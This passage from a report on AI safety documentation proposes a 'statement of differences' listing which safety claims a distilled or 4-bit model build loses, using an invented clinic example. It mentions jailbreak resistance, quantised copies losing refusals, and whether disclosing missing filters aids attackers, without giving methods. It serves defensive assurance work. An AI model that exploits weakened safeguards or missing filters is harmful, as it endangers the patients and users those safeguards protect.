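| Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) | 950 AI devices authorised by late 2024 | 60 devices had 182 recalls between them |

The 71 per cent figure is weak evidence that 510(k) devices are less safe. The FDA clears far more devices through 510(k) than it approves after a full review, so one would expect them to account for a larger share of recalls even if the two routes were equally safe. The 11.4 per cent figure lacks a comparison group of similar devices that went through a full review.

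Kadakia and colleagues provide the best evidence that problems pass from one device to the next. They found that devices whose predicates had the most serious type of recall were about 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as matched devices. The new devices may have inherited a fault from their predicates. But some types of product, such as infusion pumps, may also fail more often than others, and a new pump usually has an older pump as its predicate. Matching only partly corrects for this.

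American law does little to stop such inheritance. A manufacturer can't use a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to violate the law, but most recalls are voluntary and meet neither condition. The EU's six-month deadline is stricter in this respect, because a vendor has to revisit every model that relied on a failed reference.

About 6 per cent of AI devices were recalled, a lower rate than for devices in general, but many of them were new and had had less time to fail. About 43 per cent of their recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation on record, which suggests that comparison with an earlier product sometimes replaced a test that would have found the fault.

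None of these rates can predict how often a leaner language model will prove unsafe. A device usually does one job and its manufacturer must legally report serious failures, while a language model does thousands of jobs, often with nobody counting its mistakes. Vendors also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The device record is more useful as a warning to compare each new model with one that somebody has tested directly, and to check the tested model's descendants when it fails.

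The FDA also lets manufacturers of AI medical devices submit a **predetermined change control plan**, which lists the changes they intend to make, the tests they will run on each and the results they will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A model vendor could do the same for a compressed version by naming the compression method in advance, listing the refusal and jailbreak tests it will repeat, and promising to withhold the version if its attack success rate rises by more than two percentage points.

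## How should a vendor document what a simplified build gives up?

A vendor can give buyers a **statement of differences**, which lists how a leaner version differs from the system the vendor tested and which safety claims each difference affects. Existing documents contain some of this, but they rarely link a product change to the safety results it undermines. Customers also never see much of what vendors tell European regulators about a cheaper model, so a clinic needs a document written for buyers.

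### What existing documents tell a buyer

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a Model Documentation Form. Each item on the form is meant for one or more of the AI Office, national regulators and "downstream providers", which are businesses that build the model into their own AI systems. Vendors that follow the code give downstream providers their items without being asked, while regulators have to request theirs. If the clinic buys a finished assistant, the downstream provider is the company that built it, and the clinic may never see the form.

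A downstream provider learns the model's name and versions, its approximate size, the longest input it accepts, its intended uses, and the hardware and software it needs. If the vendor made the model by modifying or fine-tuning one already on the market, the form also lists that earlier model. But a distilled student isn't necessarily a modified version of its teacher, so the vendor might leave the teacher out. The models that generated the training data belong in another field, which only regulators can see, so the downstream provider might see only a ticked box for "synthetic data".

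Regulators can also get a hash of the model file, where one is available. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The clinic's IT contractor could use it to check that a downloaded copy is the one the vendor documented, but downstream providers don't receive the hash under the form.

The form has no field for bits per weight, safety test results, or the prompt and filters the vendor used in those tests. A 4-bit copy has as many weights as the original, so it falls in the same size range. The only clue to the compression might be a lower hardware requirement.

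Downstream providers can ask signatories for any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. That would seem to include which safety tests the vendor ran on the 4-bit file. Signatories normally have to respond within 14 days, although they can protect trade secrets. Vendors also have to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on sale, which would help anyone investigating an accident. Many open-source models are exempt from these requirements.

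Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, a model card from September 2024, contains much more about how the company made its small models, which have about 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Meta pruned larger models and then used distillation to recover performance, with Llama 3.1 models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights as teachers. The card also details how Meta made the 4-bit versions, including its use of 128 text samples for calibration. The maximum input falls from 128,000 tokens in the full-precision models to 8,000 in the 4-bit ones. That could affect safety, because an assistant may no longer have access to what a patient wrote early in a long conversation.

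Meta warns that systems using smaller models will have "a different alignment profile" and a different balance between safety and helpfulness. It tells developers to check that their system is safe enough for its use. It also recommends a small filter, Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes as suitable for on-device use. The warning includes no figures, so a buyer can't tell how much less safe the small models are, or in what respect.

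The card clearly states which results Meta carried over. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters would help an attacker, and judged that the results also applied to the smaller models. For cyberattacks, it did the same with results from the largest model. In both cases, its reason was that the new models were smaller and less capable.

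Meta compared the 4-bit versions with the originals on tests of ability. On one test of tool use, the 1-billion-weight model scored 25.7 at full precision and 15.9 or 23.7 at 4 bits, depending on the method. Meta published no such comparison for safety, even though some 4-bit copies of small Llama models made by other methods have lost most of their refusals. It also ran safety evaluations on Llama models combined with its own filters, so a deployer that leaves out the filters is not running the system that Meta evaluated.

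| Difference from the tested system | EU form, as downstream providers get it | Llama 3.2 card |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor modified an earlier model | Names the earlier model | Names the model family |
| Vendor distilled a larger model | Teacher may not appear | Names the teachers |
| Fewer bits per weight | No field | Full description |
| Shorter maximum input | Yes | Yes |
| Safety results for this version | No field | Describes testing, but gives no scores |
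| Filters used in testing | No field | Names the set of filters |
| Vendor's monitoring staff | No field | Not covered |

OpenAI's additions to its system cards have the opposite strengths. They report separate scores for cheaper models on many safety tests, and the GPT-5.6 card shows which models have activation classifiers. But although they include Luna's refusal score, they don't list the flagship's claims that no longer apply to Luna.

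### How often vendors disclose this information

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about their flagship models. A statement of differences would need several of these disclosures.

| What the company disclosed about its flagship | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Tests of ability, at release | 12 |
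| Which models it derives from | 7 |
| Tests of risk, at release | 4 |
| How well its protections work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |

Only Anthropic and IBM disclosed their flagship's parent models, its risk tests and the effect of its protections. The index doesn't cover leaner versions, but companies that publish little about their flagship are unlikely to publish more about a cheaper product.

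Every company already keeps a public change log, so a natural next step is to list the safety claims that each change affects. Version names are a bigger obstacle, because at least six companies had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it hard for a buyer to match a product to a test.

These scores are for flagships from spring 2025, before the EU code took effect. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a newer review of 13 organisations, found that progress on public disclosure was uneven and that companies increasingly shared information privately. Private disclosure could still help the clinic if the clinic receives it.

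### The car industry's list of assumptions

Suppliers of car parts often design a part before they know which car will contain it. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a **safety element out of context**. The supplier and the car maker divide the work as follows:

1. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, including the safety requirements for the part and any protections outside it.
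2. The supplier designs and tests the part under those assumptions.
3. The car maker receives the part, the evidence and the list of assumptions.
4. The car maker checks each assumption against the real car. If one is false, it works out whether safety suffers and, if so, changes the car or gets the part changed.

For example, the maker of a brake-control chip might assume that a separate timer will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if it freezes. The chip's safety figures then apply only in a car that has such a timer. Likewise, if the vendor tested a language model with a filter around it, the clinic has to install an equivalent filter or accept that the test result doesn't apply.

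Habli and colleagues also divide the work this way, with one safety argument for a general-purpose model and another for the system that contains it. A list of assumptions would connect the two. The vendor would argue that the model is safe if the assumptions are true, and the deployer would show that they are true.

The method is harder to apply to language models than to chips. Engineers know most of the ways a chip can fail, so they can list most of what its safety depends on. But a vendor may not discover that a model's refusals depend on the chat template until somebody leaves the template out. Any list of assumptions will therefore be incomplete, and the deployer still needs to test the finished system.

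Small clinics also lack the safety engineers that car makers employ, so the vendor has to word each assumption in terms a receptionist or an IT contractor can check. For example, the contractor can confirm that "a text filter checks every reply before the patient sees it", but not that "appropriate safeguards are in place".

### Safety cases that change with the product

A vendor with many products can avoid writing each safety case from scratch by using a template, which Lee and colleagues describe as a reusable blueprint for claims, arguments and evidence. The vendor could write one list of the flagship's claims and what they depend on, then record only the changes for each leaner version.

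Lee and colleagues want software to update the safety case after every design change or round of testing. Writers of older safety cases could assume that a product stayed the same after approval, but when a company builds on someone else's language model, that model may change without the company's agreement. Lee and colleagues also propose a tool that lets independent reviewers check a safety case, and a registry of approved versions.

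In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao goes further and turns each safety claim into a record that software can read. The record contains a code for the property, a description, the measure used, the result, the evidence, and the conditions under which the result applies. The evidence includes a hash of the tested model, so no one can apply the record to a different file undetected. In Zhao's example, an image classifier is 85 per cent accurate under a specified attack, and the record lists its architecture, test data and software version.

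Zhao also sets out how a claim should change when somebody changes the model:

F′ = f(F, T)

Here F is the claim about the original, T is the change, and F′ is the claim about the new version. F′ may have to be a different kind of claim from F. For example, F might be that a dataset contains no personal information, which is either true or false. Once somebody trains a model on that dataset, the relevant claim is about how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data, which is a matter of degree. If F′ falls short of the company's safety policy, the software blocks the release.

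The formula organises the evidence but doesn't replace testing. Zhao gets the new figure in this example by attacking the trained model. There is no known rule for calculating a quantised copy's refusal rate from the original's, so the vendor has to run a new test or f returns no claim.

Zhao's rule for combining models can also give too high a score. If two models that vote on an answer score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness, Zhao suggests a cautious score of 0.6 for the pair. But if they never fail on the same input, both are right only 40 per cent of the time, and a system that settles disagreements badly could score as low as 0.4. A vendor that combines several parts or changes should test the finished product.

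### The fields of a statement of differences

The format in the next table combines the supplier's assumptions from ISO 26262, the reusable templates from Lee and colleagues, and Zhao's exact record of the tested model. It isn't an established standard. The example is an invented assistant that the clinic runs on its back-office computer. The vendor distilled a model with 8 billion weights from its flagship, compressed the weights to 4 bits each, and sold the model without monitoring.

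| Field | What the vendor records | Entry for the claim about medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that a test could disprove | The model tells patients to change a dose in fewer than 1% of its replies to questions about doses |
| Configuration tested | Model file, precision, prompt, filters, reasoning effort and test data | Flagship, July release, 16 bits, standard prompt, low effort, no filters; no failures on 300 messages in English |
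| What the claim depends on | Everything that could change the result | Weights, prompt, effort, and the kind of messages |
| What changed | Each difference in the product on sale | Distilled weights, stored at 4 bits |
| Status | Holds, retested, weakened or lost | Weakened: 1 failure in 300 on the clinic's file, so the rate could be as high as 1.6% |
| Who must replace it | A named role and a specific action | Clinic's pharmacist approves every reply about doses |
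| What triggers a review | Events that make the entry out of date | New file, prompt or language; any reported dose error |

The vendor needs strict definitions for the status field:

- **Holds** means that the flagship's evidence carries over to this version without a repeat of the original test.
- **Retested** means that the vendor repeated the test on the version it is selling, and the result met a limit it had set beforehand.
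- **Weakened** means that the evidence supports only a smaller claim, which the vendor has to state.
- **Lost** means that no evidence supports the claim for this version.

A vendor that hasn't checked has to write "lost", because a safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. The small model may still resist jailbreaks well, but "lost" means the clinic has no reason to count on it.

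The single failure matters to the clinic, even though the difference between 1 and 1.6 per cent may look small. Suppose 20 patients a night ask about doses. The assistant would give a bad instruction about once a fortnight at one failure in 300, and about every three nights at 1.6 per cent. The clinic could hold these replies until the pharmacist arrives in the morning to check them. If it has no pharmacist or doctor who can check them, it shouldn't let the assistant answer questions about doses.

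### The rest of the clinic's statement

The next two tables cover six more of the vendor's claims, again with invented figures. The first shows what the vendor tested and how the clinic's version differs.

| Claim about the flagship | Configuration tested | What it depends on | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 99% of plainly harmful requests | Standard prompt, no filters | Weights, prompt and chat template | Distilled, 4-bit weights |
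| Resists 97% of jailbreaks | Standard prompt, no filters | Weights, prompt and chat template | Distilled, 4-bit weights |
| Can't break into a well-protected network | Weeks of expert testing, with hacking tools and no filters | The model's ability and tools | Weaker model, no tools |
| Filters stop 95% of harmful answers | Full product | A detector built for the flagship's weights | No filter |
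| Staff block repeat abusers within a day | Vendor's records from real use | Logs, accounts and staff | Vendor sees no traffic |
| Gives harmful replies to 20 in 100,000 messages | Replayed chats from the vendor's users | Weights, filters and users | All three |

The second table shows what the clinic can still rely on and what it has to do.

| Claim | Status | Who must replace it | What triggers a review |
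|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | Retested: 98% on the clinic's file, against a limit of 97% | Nobody | New file or further training |
| Resists jailbreaks | Lost: no test on this version | Practice manager limits access to registered patients | Opening the assistant to the public |
| Can't break into networks | Holds: much weaker than the flagship on three kinds of hacking test | Nobody | New tools or further training |
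| Filters stop harmful answers | Lost | IT contractor installs a text filter that also checks for advice on doses | New model or new filter |
| Staff block abusers | Lost | Practice manager reads alerts daily and can close accounts | Manager leaves or goes on holiday |
| Rate of harmful replies | Lost | Nurse checks ten random replies from each night | Any harmful reply, or a new group of patients |

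The clinic loses four of the seven claims but can partly replace each one. It also has a list of jobs to assign before the assistant answers its first patient. As in the car industry, the buyer should write "yes" or "no" beside each job and return a copy to the vendor. If the clinic answers "no" to the filter, the vendor knows the model will run without one and can advise against it or refuse the sale.

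Some of the replacements depend on each other. An alert from the contractor's filter does little good if the practice manager is on holiday and nobody else reads it. The vendor can show this by listing the filter as something the manager's job depends on, just as Zhao's records link a general claim to the specific ones beneath it.

The local version may be safer in some respect, for instance because the clinic's computer is offline. If so, the vendor should document this as a new claim with its own evidence and conditions, and shouldn't use it to offset a lost filter.

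The statement should include the hash of the exact 4-bit file. If the contractor later downloads another file with the same name, its hash will probably differ, and every claim that depends on the weights becomes "lost" until someone checks the new file.

### Can small vendors afford it?

A small vendor may have nobody to write such a document. Companies in the transparency index had four weeks to report on 100 items and could get up to two more weeks if they asked. Wan and colleagues report that one company declined because its team was too busy.

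A statement with seven claims is far shorter, and the vendor can mark a claim "lost" without running any tests. Most of the work is retesting, and the vendor can retest only the claims its customers care about most. For example, a nurse can check 300 replies about medicines in about five hours.

This reply works less well for a vendor that builds on another company's model. If that company never published the configuration it tested, the vendor can't tell what has changed. It can ask, and the EU code gives it some right to an answer, but if it gets no answer, it has to mark almost every claim as lost. Large vendors could solve much of the problem by publishing the first three fields for each claim about a flagship, since they already have the information.

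### Would it help attackers?

A list of missing protections could help an attacker choose which product to target. Google raised a related concern when it withheld details of its training compute from the index, arguing that specific numbers could help bad actors work out more about its approach.

Buyers need to know that a filter is missing, but they don't need its settings or the prompts that defeat it. An attacker who has downloaded the model can find out in minutes whether it refuses harmful requests, so the warning reveals little. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

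The objection is stronger when the vendor knows of an attack that works on copies it can't update. Customers can't protect themselves from an attack they haven't been told about, but describing it will lead more people to use it. The vendor can mark the claim as lost and tell customers how to limit the damage, while keeping the attack method secret. Some attackers will still infer that a weakness exists and look for it, however the statement is worded.

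### Why would a vendor publish bad news?

A vendor that lists four lost claims may look worse than a competitor that lists none, even if their products are identical. Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies publish less about risks than about abilities because reports of risk could expose them to lawsuits. Voluntary disclosure has become less common. The summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74 per cent the year before.

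The best reply is that business customers may reward openness. The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM uses trustworthiness in its advertising. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask about them. But selling to businesses isn't enough by itself, since Amazon, which the index also puts in this group, scored only 39 out of 100.

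A large hospital group could refuse to buy a simplified build without a statement of what it gives up, but a single clinic has little bargaining power. Clinics could buy jointly, or a health authority could require the same form from every supplier. Without such pressure, this objection has no good answer, because a vendor that expects to lose sales by being honest has a strong reason to stay quiet.

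### What if nobody reads it?

A small clinic may file the statement without reading it. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. There is even less evidence for a statement of differences. A vendor could test whether the statement changes what customers do by giving it to half of its new customers and checking a month later how many in each half had installed a filter.

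Software can reduce how much of the statement the clinic has to read. The vendor's installer could check the hash of the model file and prevent the assistant from starting until a filter is running. An AI system could also summarise the statement for the clinic. When Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on six companies, it found more information than the researchers did on an average of 13 indicators per company and less on 8. An expert still had to remove irrelevant findings, and the clinic may have nobody who can do that.

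A health authority could also read the statement on its clinics' behalf, reviewing each product once and keeping the result in a registry like the one Lee and colleagues propose. Each clinic would then need only a one-page list of jobs.

No installer or registry can make sure that people do those jobs. The software can require a name beside "reads the alerts every day", but the practice manager can type one in and forget about it. For replies about doses, the vendor can build the check into the product by holding each reply until the pharmacist approves it. For reading alerts and checking random replies, the vendor has to rely on the clinic and has no good remedy if the clinic doesn't do it.
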